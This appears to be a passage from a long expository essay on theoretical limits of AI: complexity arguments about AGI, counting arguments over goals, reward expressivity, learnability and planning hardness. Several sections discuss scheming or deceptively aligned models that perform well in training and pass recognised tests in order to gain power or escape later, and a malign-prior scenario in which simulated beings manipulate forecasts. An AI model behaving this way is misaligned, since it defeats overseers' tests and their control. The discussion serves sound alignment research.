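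The proof starts from a problem already known to be hard. Someone receives examples of inputs with yes-or-no labels, and a promise that either some short program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The task is to say which. If Dr. Ingenia had an efficient method, that person could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program did noticeably better than chance, some short program must predict the labels perfectly. An efficient method for Dr. Ingenia's task would therefore solve the hard problem efficiently too.

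*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in this argument. The hard problem allows any examples that a computer can generate efficiently, whereas Dr. Ingenia's examples come from people. A method that works on human behaviour might fail on arbitrary examples, in which case it would not help solve the hard problem. The proof shows that no efficient method can learn from every possible source of examples, a result researchers have accepted since the 1980s.

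To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs". The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also imply that nobody can train a network to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. Networks have done this since 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Photographs have a structure that makes them learnable, and some network designs suit that structure particularly well. Human behaviour has structure too. For instance, someone who records people playing chess will mostly see legal moves.

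Van Rooij and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the real difficulty because they gave Dr. Ingenia ideal conditions. Guerzhoy answers that they made her task easier in some respects but harder in another: her method had to work on every source of examples. If so, the result is no longer a lower bound.

People can carry out algorithms, including ones whose outputs look random, and one might use this fact to try to repair the proof. Guerzhoy doubts that people can execute arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is small. When they use pen and paper, the data could include the intermediate steps, which would make learning easier, as in Malach's theorem. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, learning is impossible. But this shows little about intelligence in general, since a person without the key to room 12 is in the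 same position as the robot without it.

The low standard for success also weakens the claim. Language models predict what people write next far better than chance, so training has already met the standard for this kind of behaviour. This suggests that human data are among the easier cases, though it doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns how difficulty grows as situations become more complex. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is learnable, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable.

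Even the general theorem depends on an unproven assumption. The problem at its base is NP-hard, so an efficient method for solving it would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. Whether such methods exist is essentially the P versus NP question, which is still open. The intractability result fails if they do. Otherwise, learning from arbitrary examples is intractable, although it might not take exponential time, and Guerzhoy's objection remains. Proving that human behaviour in particular is too hard to learn would first require a precise mathematical description of it, which nobody has.

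## Do counts of possible programs predict which goals appear?

A network that can represent a policy for delivering boxes to room 12 can also represent countless policies that match it throughout training and do something else afterwards. Some researchers infer from the number of such policies that training will probably produce one of them. In the general form given by *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, an X is much more likely. For example, the goals compatible with human survival may be a tiny fraction of possible goals, so a superintelligent AI will probably have some other goal.

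Universality theorems and the orthogonality thesis can at most show that the space of possible programs is large. Estimating the probability that a particular goal appears also requires an account of how training selects a program from that space.

### Goals that fit the same training

In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) imagines a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins. If every gold object in training is a coin, a model that pursues gold things in general earns the same reward. Developers can separate the two goals by adding gold cupcakes and rewarding only the coins. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes a real case in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the edge of the screen, and the agent learned to go right instead. Moving the coin during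 training solves that problem.

Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it has goals beyond the training episode and performs well in order to gain power later for itself or other AIs. Hubinger calls this deceptive alignment. More varied training can't expose a schemer, because a schemer will pass any test it recognises as a test.

The "strict" counting argument for schemers is that a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal. More schemers than non-schemers would therefore earn high reward, so we should expect training to select a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version, in which the many ways of becoming a schemer are only a reason to give that possibility substantial weight, unless someone shows that training avoids it. He calls this "not especially principled", but thinks some version of the counting argument underlies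 most other arguments for expecting schemers.

Hubinger illustrates his counting argument with an analogy. Suppose God wants people to follow the Bible. Christ does so because he has exactly God's goals, and there is only one way to have those. Martin Luther does so because he wants to do whatever the Bible commands, and there are several ways to point to the Bible. Blaise Pascal, who represents the deceptive model, does so because he fears punishment, and he could care about anything else. There are far more Pascals, so it should take fewer bits to specify one. A Pascal is slower, however, because he has to work out each time that obedience serves his own ends. Hubinger doubts that selecting for speed will help much, because he thinks that models selected this way generalise badly. He also leaves open how strongly training favours deception. A bias of 10 bits would mean odds of about a thousand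 to one, which developers might overcome fairly easily, while a bias of 10,000 bits might require completely different training methods.

### The same count predicts that networks never generalise

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas a network that only memorises its training examples can do anything on new inputs. Far more functions memorise than generalise, so by the logic of the parody, training should produce networks that memorise.

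Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems and generalised to new ones. There are 100 million pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible functions, a number with about 430 million digits. A function picked at random from those that fit the 992 examples would have only a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting any new problem right. Wider networks usually generalise better, although the same count implies they should generalise worse because they can represent more functions.

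Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but do badly on new examples. Belrose and Pope show this with an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored under 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, avoiding the bad solutions even though they were often close to good ones.

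Both counts rely on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when nothing is known to favour one. The result depends on how one divides the outcomes. If the warehouse robot's possible goals are "room 12" and "anything else", room 12 gets a probability of one half. If each of the forty rooms is a separate goal, it gets one fortieth. Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. The parody alone can't support such a low figure, because removing a reason to expect schemers isn't evidence against them. Belrose and Pope also need their further claims about what networks favour.

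In a comment on the essay, Carlsmith defends the hazy version. In his example, Bob ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes should take seriously the possibility that he ate at a Chinese restaurant. The city also has far more cinemas than golf courses, but learning that Bob went golfing last week would hardly change the guess about dinner. Similarly, counting might still be a reasonable way to predict goals even though it failed for memorisation.

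But the restaurant example works partly because a city has a thousand Chinese restaurants only if many people eat in them, so their number is evidence of what people choose. The number of possible goals gives no such evidence about which goals training produces. Carlsmith also argues, more convincingly, that to show schemers are unlikely, critics must name the property that makes training avoid memorisation and then show that it makes training avoid schemers too. The obvious candidate is a preference for simplicity, but a schemer's goal might be very simple.

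### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger replied to Belrose and Pope that they had counted the wrong things. He argued for counting programs, as the universal prior does, and wrote that "what matters is the size of the core logic". Under this count, a program that needs n bits has weight 2^(−n), whatever bits come after it. Spare bits that do nothing count as much as spare bits that determine how a network treats new inputs.

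This gives the right answer for addition. Each of the 992 sums takes about 14.3 bits to write down, so a program that memorises them needs about 14,200 bits. If a program that adds needs 500 bits, it outweighs all the memorising programs together by a factor of more than 2^13,000, even though those programs can treat new sums in any way. Hubinger concludes that counts of this kind "strongly predict that you won't learn to memorize".

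He then applies the method to deception. He assumes that a model consists of a world model, a search procedure and an objective, and that only the objective differs between candidates. Let a be the length in bits of the simplest intended objective. Let l be the number of bits needed to specify that the objective is a long-term one, and b the number of further bits that spell out which. The intended objective has weight 2^(−a). Each particular long-term objective has weight 2^(−(l + b)), but there are 2^b of them, so their total weight is

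2^b · 2^(−(l + b)) = 2^(−l).

Deception is therefore more likely whenever l is less than a, even if each deceptive objective is more complicated than the intended one. With a = 30, l = 20 and b = 15, each long-term objective has 1/32 the weight of the intended one, but all 32,768 of them together outweigh it by 1,024 to 1.

The calculation is valid, and the parody doesn't undermine it. The conclusion depends on whether l is less than a, which Hubinger accepts is open to dispute. He thinks the truth is probably even worse, with a greater than l + b. A capable model already represents what its trainers want, so its objective may only have to point to that part of its world model. Hubinger expects a reliable pointer to be hard to specify, and compares the problem to a duckling following the first thing it sees instead of its mother. But an objective of getting gold coins forever also has to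 point to something in the world model, so it's not obvious which objective takes more bits to specify.

The calculation also leaves out objectives that are neither exactly as intended nor deceptive. Another commenter pointed out that an AI system might care about something very closely tied to reward, have no long-term aim, and could be safe enough in practice. Hubinger agreed that this complicates the model. A large count of unintended goals therefore doesn't indicate which kind to expect, since it would include both a robot that prefers the room nearest the charger and a robot that plans to take over the warehouse.

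### Does program length describe what training favours?

The length of a program depends on the universal machine that runs it. If a and l differ by ten bits, a change of machine could easily reverse their order. Hubinger leaves the choice of machine open but suggests using one whose prior generalises about as well as real training does. Many machines would meet that standard for tasks like addition, but their priors could still favour different goals.

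Belrose and Pope object more fundamentally that training adjusts the weights of a network whose structure and running time are fixed, rather than searching through programs of different lengths. Experiments by Altabaa and colleagues support them by showing that training doesn't simply favour the shortest program. A program that reports whether a string contains an odd number of 1s fits on one line, yet the transformers in these experiments couldn't learn the task even for eight-bit strings.

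Hubinger would accept a count based on program length or one over the weights of an actual network, and there is some evidence that a count over weights would be informative. His talk cites work by Mingard and colleagues, who compared training a network by ordinary gradient descent with drawing weights at random repeatedly until they fit the data. The two methods produced particular solutions with fairly similar probabilities. If this holds for large models, the chance of getting a goal depends mostly on the share of well-fitting weight settings that produce it. But nobody knows how to do this count for schemers, and Hubinger agrees that researchers don't understand the weights well enough.

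It is also unclear whether a network has a separate objective to count. Belrose and Pope describe a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system has an explicit internal objective, but it wouldn't plan to blackmail the hospital's administrators into cancelling all future surgery. With enough plans to choose from, it would pick one that fools the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. Belrose and Pope conclude that goals are just a way of describing behaviour, and that we should predict them from the behaviour in the training data. Carlsmith replies that people have explicit goals that explain what they do, as when someone books a flight because they want to go to New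 York. Both examples are convincing, and it is unclear which an advanced AI will resemble. If it resembles the hospital system, counting its possible objectives reveals little about its behaviour.

### What networks have been found to prefer

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) directly measured a bias toward simplicity in OpenAI's GPT-3. They generated number sequences from small formulas built from addition, multiplication and integer division, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest formula that produces it, then measured the probability that GPT-3 gave each sequence. The probability fell exponentially as complexity rose, much as it does in Solomonoff's prior. The bias was stronger in the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, than in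 the small versions.

GPT-3's training text could explain this result, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested untrained GPT-2 models with random weights. The models produced strings of ten symbols, and the complexity of each string was the length of the shortest block that generates it by repetition. A string of ten zeros has complexity 1, and 0101010101 has complexity 2. The untrained models also produced simple strings exponentially more often, and trained GPT-2 models had an even stronger preference for them. In another test, a small network designed for images did well on tables of data about subjects like flight delays, although the tables have no spatial structure. Goldblum and colleagues could explain nearly all of this success by a preference for simple solutions.

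These results make it much less surprising that networks generalise, and they weaken the case for any count that treats all functions alike. They also give Hubinger's weighted count some support. But the formulas in the first test can't express every computation, and the second test measures little more than repetition. An untrained network that prints the same symbol ten times has no goal. To infer a bias toward simple goals from a bias toward simple strings, one would need to know that networks store goals in a form where the same bias applies.

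Belrose and Pope expect training to avoid schemers. They point to evidence that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to behave well until some subtle cue reveals a chance to escape, and then behave completely differently. Carlsmith replies that a schemer pursues the same goal before and after the cue. A schemer is therefore complicated when described by its behaviour but simple when described by its goal, and the measurements made so far don't establish which description matters to training.

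The most relevant experiments use training data that two rules fit equally well. Hubinger describes one in which all shapes of one kind were blue and all shapes of another kind were red. When researchers swapped the colours, the networks always sorted by colour rather than shape. Counting the candidate rules would have suggested even odds. The agent that went right instead of looking for the coin is a similar case. Both show that training can consistently select a rule that nobody intended, which is a real concern. But training selected these rules because they were easy to learn, and researchers have to run the experiment to find out which rule is easier.

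### Simulated worlds inside the universal prior

So far, the universal prior has served as a rough model of training. In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that the prior itself would be dangerous to rely on, even for someone who only wanted predictions. His argument has roughly five steps:

1. Some short programs simulate entire universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings evolve in some of them.
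2. Some of these beings realise that forecasters elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions.
3. The prior includes programs that simulate such a universe and print whatever appears at some easily described place in it. The beings can control what appears there.
4. They use it to print exactly what a forecaster is about to observe, so their program keeps its weight as data arrive.
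5. When the forecaster faces a decision that matters to them, they print whatever will lead to the choice they want.

The true explanation of the data might have less weight than the beings' program. It must include the laws of our universe and the location of the forecaster's data within it, and the location could take many bits to specify. The beings can work out for themselves where someone is likely to be using the prior. Suppose the laws take 300 bits in both cases and the location of the robot's camera takes 200, so the true explanation has 500 bits. The beings' chosen place takes 30 bits, and they imitate a billion different forecasters, so picking out the right one takes another 30. Their program then has 360 bits, which gives it 2^140 times as much weight as the true explanation. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

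Solomonoff's bound doesn't exclude this. Suppose the beings' program has a weight of 0.9 when it finally prints a false prediction, and the true explanation has 0.1. The forecaster loses log₂ 10 bits, about 3.3, and relies on the true explanation from then on. If that explanation is a 500-bit program that always predicts the next bit with certainty, there can be at most 500 times when the forecaster gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less, however long the data continue. That would be excellent for weather forecasting, but it may not be good enough if one wrong prediction can lead someone to build a machine that the beings designed.

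Several steps are open to doubt. The beings must care about influencing other universes, guess which universal machine defines the forecaster's prior, and imitate the forecaster's data without a serious mistake. Different groups of beings might also want different things and work against each other. The true explanation could have more weight from the start if our location has a very short description on that machine. These objections make the argument speculative but don't refute it, because they all concern the number and abilities of beings nobody has observed.

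For practical purposes, the better objection is that nobody can run the universal prior. Belrose grants that it may be malign in Christiano's sense, and takes this as a reason not to use it as a model of machine learning. The essay suggests that Christiano's argument inspired much of the current concern about scheming. One commenter disputed this history, because the concern is older and the usual arguments about trained models never involve simulated civilisations.

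The beings' program gets its high weight because the universal prior ignores running time. A program that simulates a universe for billions of years gets the same weight as an equally short one that prints zeros. But as Goldblum and colleagues note, a transformer does a bounded amount of computation for each input, which already prevents it from implementing many simple algorithms. It can't simulate the evolution of a civilisation before predicting each word. The same limit rules out simulating our own universe exactly, so a practical predictor has to rely on shortcuts, and Christiano's comparison of 500 bits with 360 doesn't apply to shortcuts.

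Despite the limit, a large predictor might still contain a part that reasons about its own situation and predicts accurately only as long as that serves its ends. This is Hubinger's deceptive model again, a more modest danger that doesn't require a simulated universe. Hubinger considers it unlikely, though not impossible, in models trained purely to predict, and worries more about the training that comes afterwards. Carlsmith likewise limits his estimate to goal-directed models trained on varied, long tasks. So even defenders of counting arguments expect the answer to depend on the kind of training.

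### What the arguments need besides universality

A plain count of functions works only if training is roughly equally likely to produce any function that fits, and the addition network shows that it isn't. Hubinger's weighted count assumes that program lengths match what training favours, that goals are separable from the rest of the network, and that the intended goal takes more bits to specify than a long-term goal of any kind. Christiano's argument requires a predictor with practically unlimited computing time, and beings with the motive and skill to exploit that predictor.

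Researchers can test the premises about training by repeating the colours-and-shapes experiment with goals. They would train many networks on data that fit two goals equally well, then change the environment so that the goals conflict. This works for a robot that may have learned to seek the charger instead of room 12, but less well for a schemer, which would head for room 12 if it recognised the experiment.

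## Which goals can be stated, learned and physically reached?

Counting possible goals requires a clear definition of a goal. Under the loosest definition, anything that behaves at all has a goal. Under stricter definitions, simple rewards cannot express some goals, no fixed amount of experience is enough to learn others, and no machine can achieve some.

### Every policy maximises something

Decision theorists usually describe an agent's goal with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Some writers on AI risk inferred that a capable AI would avoid inconsistent choices and therefore pursue goals. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the theorem cannot support this inference, because every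 policy maximises some utility function if an "outcome" can be a whole history of observations and actions.

The construction is simple. Take any policy π and define

u(history) = the sum of 2^(−t) over all cycles t in which the agent acts as π prescribes.

An agent that always follows π scores 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and no agent can score more. If π makes the warehouse robot spin on the spot, the spinning robot maximises u. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches around. Wyeth and Hutter's requirement that u be continuous doesn't exclude such functions, because all the cycles after the tenth together add less than a thousandth to the score.

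So knowing only that a system "has a utility function" doesn't let us predict what it will do. A machine that replays a fixed list of wheel movements also maximises a utility function of this kind, but it fails the stricter test of goal pursuit if someone moves its starting point.

AI Impacts defends the weaker claim that such arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. That claim needs the premise that the agent cares about results, such as where the boxes end up. Suppose the robot would use one unit of charge to move a box from room 12 to room 13, another to move it to room 14, and a third to bring it back to room 12. The box ends up where it started, and the robot has three fewer units of charge. This is a waste if charge and deliveries matter, but not if the robot's utility function rewards moving the box in a circle. Developers who grade their systems on results would train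 this behaviour away, so the premise may well hold for many AI agents. In that case, the theorem only describes goal-directedness that training produced.

### A task that no simple reward expresses

Most reinforcement learning uses a sum of step-by-step rewards, which is narrower than a utility function over histories. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in his "reward hypothesis" that everything people mean by goals and purposes fits this form. The usual kind of reward, called a Markov reward, depends only on the current state and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that this kind of reward cannot express some tasks.

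One of their examples is an exclusive or, meaning "one or the other but not both". In a warehouse version, the robot passes junction A and then junction B on every round, whichever way it turns. To wear its wheels evenly, it should turn left at one junction and right at the other, in either order. The designer can choose four rewards: a_L and a_R for turning left and right at A, and b_L and b_R for the same turns at B.

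| Policy | Reward per round | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Left at A, right at B | a_L + b_R | Yes |
| Right at A, left at B | a_R + b_L | Yes |
| Left at both | a_L + b_L | No |
| Right at both | a_R + b_R | No |

The two acceptable policies together earn a_L + a_R + b_L + b_R, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy earned more than each unacceptable one, the first total would be larger, which is impossible whatever the four numbers are. Discounting later rewards doesn't help, because it multiplies both b terms by the same factor.

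The practical loss is small here, because a designer who wants even wear can reward "left at A, right at B" and ignore the alternative. The problem is more serious when one reward has to work in several environments. Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have a suitable reward in each environment but no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer who doesn't know where the agent will operate may be unable to write a suitable reward.

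Such tasks are also not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

Adding a little memory to the robot's state solves the wheel problem. If the state at B includes the direction the robot took at A, the designer can give a reward of 1 for turning the other way. The limit therefore depends on what the designer counts as part of the state.

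### When a reward is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, and between gambles whose prizes are histories. The preferences must meet five conditions:

1. Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
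3. Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of the two it prefers.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal indifference: putting the same experience t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t.

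The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. All five hold if and only if there are a reward r and a discount factor γ such that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

for every experience t and every history h, and the agent prefers whatever has the higher expected u. Bowling and colleagues also provide a version of this theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

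The wheel task fails the fifth condition. After a left turn at A, the robot should prefer right to left at B, and after a right turn it should prefer left to right. Multiplying a difference by a positive factor cannot change its sign, and multiplying it by zero would make the robot indifferent.

A goal that meets only the first four conditions still has a reward, which is the amount by which each new experience raises the utility of the history so far. But calculating this reward may require a record of the entire history. AIXI's environments are programs that can keep such a record, which is one reason AIXI covers more goals than an ordinary reinforcement learner with the same sensors.

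Some sensible-sounding goals violate the earlier conditions. Suppose a robot should deliver as many boxes as possible while scraping at most one shelf a day on average. Plan A delivers 10 boxes with one scrape, plan B delivers 20 with two scrapes, and plan C delivers 5 with none. The robot should prefer A to B, because B breaks the limit. Now suppose it tosses a coin each morning and follows C on heads. If it follows B on tails, it averages 12.5 boxes and one scrape, which is within the limit. If it follows A on tails, it averages only 7.5 boxes. It should now prefer B to A on tails, which violates independence.

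*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a reward function cannot represent goals whose parts are impossible to compare or measure on a common scale, as some philosophers believe of justice and mercy. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions under which a reward function can represent three further classes of goals: those with several objectives, those that are sensitive to risk, and "modal" goals. Modal goals, such as always being able to get back to the charger, concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

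People can state all these goals in a sentence, so a system that takes instructions in words avoids the problem of stating them as rewards. Developers who train it with rewards still face the problem.

Goals about an endless future raise a different difficulty, because even a clearly stated one may have no best policy. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent may act once, at a time of its choosing, and gets 1 − 1/t if it acts at step t. Suppose the robot can send off one lorry under this rule, with t counted in days. Sending it is worth 0.9 on day 10 and 0.99 on day 100, so waiting another day is always better, but a robot that waits forever gets nothing. The lack of a best policy does little harm by itself, because a robot that accepts a result within 1% of the limit can send the lorry on day 100.

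### Learning never to enter the hazard

Endless goals cause more trouble for an agent that has to learn how its world works. Engineers often write goals such as "eventually reach room 12" and "never enter the stairwell" in linear temporal logic, which adds words like "next", "eventually" and "always" to ordinary logic. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, asked which of these goals an agent can learn with a guarantee. The guarantee is that, for any required precision and confidence, a number of trials fixed in advance is enough to find a nearly optimal policy. That number may depend on how many states and actions there are, but not on the unknown probabilities of moving from one state to another.

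They proved that a goal has such a guarantee if and only if some fixed number of steps always settles whether the agent has achieved it. "Stay out of the stairwell for the next 1,000 minutes" qualifies, but "never enter the stairwell" doesn't.

For example, suppose the robot is on an icy ramp and has a front brake and a rear brake. Each minute it must use one of them. One brake has a tiny probability p of letting the robot slide safely onto level floor, where it stays. The other has the same probability of letting it slide into the stairwell. Otherwise, nothing happens. The robot doesn't know which brake is which. A robot that always uses the safe brake will never fall, so the best policy achieves the goal with certainty.

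If nothing happens during its trials, the robot has learned nothing about the difference and can only guess. The chance that it sees even one slide in N trials is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. To choose a good policy with confidence 1 − δ, it needs at least

N = log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

trials. The table gives this number for a confidence of 90%, together with what happens to a robot that picks the wrong brake.

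| Chance of a slide per minute | Trials needed | Wrong brake: falls within 1,000 minutes | Wrong brake: falls eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | About 1,600 | 63% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | About 1.6 million | 0.1% | 100% |
| 1 in a billion | About 1.6 billion | 0.0001% | 100% |

For any number of trials the designer chooses, some value of p makes that number far too small. This hardly matters when the goal has a deadline, because a danger too rare to appear in the trials is also unlikely to occur before the deadline. But if there is no deadline, even the rarest danger eventually occurs. Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on goals of this kind and found that the number of samples needed kept rising as p fell.

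A designer can avoid the result, but each method below changes the goal, weakens the guarantee or adds knowledge about the world. A designer who knows that no relevant probability is below one in a million can work out how many trials are enough. The designer can also set a deadline, accept whatever precision the robot has reached when the trials end, or discount the future so that a fall in ten thousand years hardly counts.

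A very large class of goals is still learnable in principle. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) prove in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that a goal can be learned with a guarantee if it is continuous, the same condition under which Wyeth and Hutter guarantee an optimal policy. If, in addition, a program can approximate the goal's value to any desired precision, the learning also takes only finitely many computing steps.

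The guarantee has two weaknesses. The number of trials must be finite but may be astronomically large. The guarantee also assumes that the agent can return to its starting point at any time while learning, which a robot at the bottom of a stairwell cannot do.

### Finding a plan in a known world

Even if the robot knows exactly how its world works, finding a plan can be too hard for any computer in practice. In the standard form of the problem, a state is a list of facts that are each true or false. Each action requires some facts to hold and changes others, and the question is whether any sequence of actions leads from the start to the goal. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that this problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

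One difficulty is that a goal with a short description can require an enormous plan. Suppose the door to room 12 has thirty latches, all closed. The robot can flip the first latch at any time. It can flip any other latch only when the one just before it is closed and all those before that are open. The rules of this old puzzle, known as the Chinese rings, fit in three sentences, but opening all thirty latches takes 715,827,882 flips, or nearly 23 years at one flip a second.

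Planning is harder still when actions have uncertain results and the agent cannot see the whole state. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that if plans can be of any length, no algorithm can determine in every case whether some plan reaches the goal with more than a given probability. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the problem is undecidable, like Turing's halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops.

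In October 2026, an AI system from OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a problem about making a logical formula true, takes exponential time. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed it, but the results in this section did not. Bylander's proof compares planning with a whole class of problems, and the comparison holds however fast 3-SAT can be solved. The undecidability proof makes no assumption about speed, and Yang and colleagues' theorem about temporal goals is about the number of trials, not computing steps. Faster algorithms for 3-SAT may help find short plans, since many planning programs turn the search for a plan into a similar formula. But for the thirty latches, the formula would have to describe hundreds of millions of steps.

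All these theorems are about the hardest cases. They refute the claim that an agent could plan efficiently for every goal anyone can describe, but they don't show how many of the goals people care about are hard. A phone can find a route to room 12, for example, in milliseconds.

### From computing anything to building anything

A universal computer can run every program, but its output is only symbols. In the late 1940s, von Neumann asked what a machine would need to be universal at building things. He designed one for an imaginary world, a grid of square cells in which each cell has 29 possible states and changes according to its neighbours. His universal constructor reads a coded description of a machine from a tape, then extends an arm into an empty part of the grid and builds that machine there. If the tape describes the constructor itself, the constructor builds a copy of itself and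 then copies the tape. Arthur Burks completed the design and published it in 1966, after von Neumann's death.

The constructor uses Turing's idea of giving one machine a description of another as data. But it is universal only for machines of a certain kind, and its world contains patterns that nothing can build. Edward Moore proved in 1962 that if different patterns in such a world can turn into the same one, some patterns have no possible predecessor. Such a pattern can exist only at the beginning of time. Anyone can still describe it cell by cell, and a computer inside that world could store and print the description. The goal "make this pattern" is therefore easy to state and compute with, but no machine in that world could achieve it.

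The physicist Dominik Janzing asked in 2010 whether a world could be free of such obstacles. He calls a world of cells physically universal if, for any finite region and any transformation of its contents, one can set the surrounding cells so that the world's laws carry out the transformation. This is much more demanding than computational universality. A world where computers can be built may still allow walls that nothing outside can break, which make it impossible to transform what is behind them. Luke Schaeffer constructed the first physically universal world of cells in 2014.

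Schaeffer's result shows that physical universality is consistent, but it concerns an invented cellular automaton and doesn't establish that our world is physically universal. The definition also allows someone to set every cell outside the region exactly as needed. An agent controls very little of its surroundings, so most transformations may be beyond it even in a physically universal world.

In his constructor theory, Deutsch has tried to rewrite physics in terms of constructors, which are things that can cause a transformation and remain able to cause it again, as catalysts and robots can. A transformation is possible if no law of nature limits how accurately and reliably constructors could perform it. A universal constructor could perform every possible transformation if it had the instructions and materials. Which goals it could achieve therefore depends on the laws of physics. The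 definition also takes the instructions as given, though someone has to discover them first.

A goal can be computable and still be physically out of reach. Suppose the warehouse robot has to get a box to room 12, 90 metres away, in ten seconds, but its top speed is 2 metres a second. A program can quickly calculate the best route and confirm that the trip will take 45 seconds, but a better program would not make the box arrive on time.

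A faster robot could deliver the box in time, and a universal constructor could have built one beforehand. A clever agent might also order a forklift or ask a person to carry the box. Intelligence can therefore help an agent reach more goals, but not every goal. No agent can deliver a box from Mars to Earth in ten seconds, because even light takes at least three minutes to make the trip. Genewein and colleagues likewise caution that a superintelligence far beyond human level would not be omnipotent.

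### What competence at many goals requires

Richens and colleagues start from goal pursuit instead of computation. They prove that an agent must contain a model of its environment if, for every goal of up to n steps (with n above 1), its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Someone could recover that model from the agent's choices alone. The proof assumes that the environment is finite, has fixed probabilities and is completely visible to the agent, and that the agent has at least two actions to choose from.

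The method works like a series of bets. Suppose the door to room 12 sticks, and a push opens it 70% of the time. An examiner gives the robot a choice of two goals. It can press a green button and then have the door open on at most k of the next 100 pushes, or press a red button and have it open on more than k. The robot cannot change how often the door opens, so it can only choose the likelier result. It should press red when k is 50 and green when k is 90. The examiner raises k from 0 to 100 and notes where the robot switches. The switch should come near 70, so the examiner can estimate the probability without testing the door or looking inside the robot.

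An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, when the two results are about equally likely. The bound given earlier limits the resulting error, depending on n, δ and the true probability P. A series of 100 pushes takes about 201 steps, because each push and its result count separately. With δ = 0.2 and P = 0.7, the error is at most about 0.05. The proof uses only a small set of goals like these, so competence at a few well-chosen tasks implies knowledge that would be useful for many others.

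The bound is much weaker for rare events. If the door jams for good once in a thousand pushes, P is 0.001 and the bound is about 0.0035, more than three times P. A robot could meet the standard and still behave as if the door never jammed. To bring the bound below P, the robot would have to be competent at goals of about 2,500 steps. The theorem also assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover a permanent jam or a fall into the stairwell. Its guarantees are therefore weakest for the rare or irreversible dangers that make "never enter the hazard" hard to learn.

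There is also an exception for short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only at goals it must achieve with its next move, nobody can recover any of the probabilities from its choices. Such an agent needs to know which action is best for each goal, but not how good that action is. It makes the same choice whether its two options succeed 90% and 80% of the time or 9% and 8%. For longer goals, it has to weigh one chain of events against another, which requires the actual probabilities.

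The original proof covers only agents that never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that do, provided their failure rate δ is below one half, though the recovered model is less accurate. Such agents therefore cannot avoid learning about their world by randomising. The paper also extends the result to environments that the agent can see only in part, and to agents that are competent at far fewer goals than the original definition requires.

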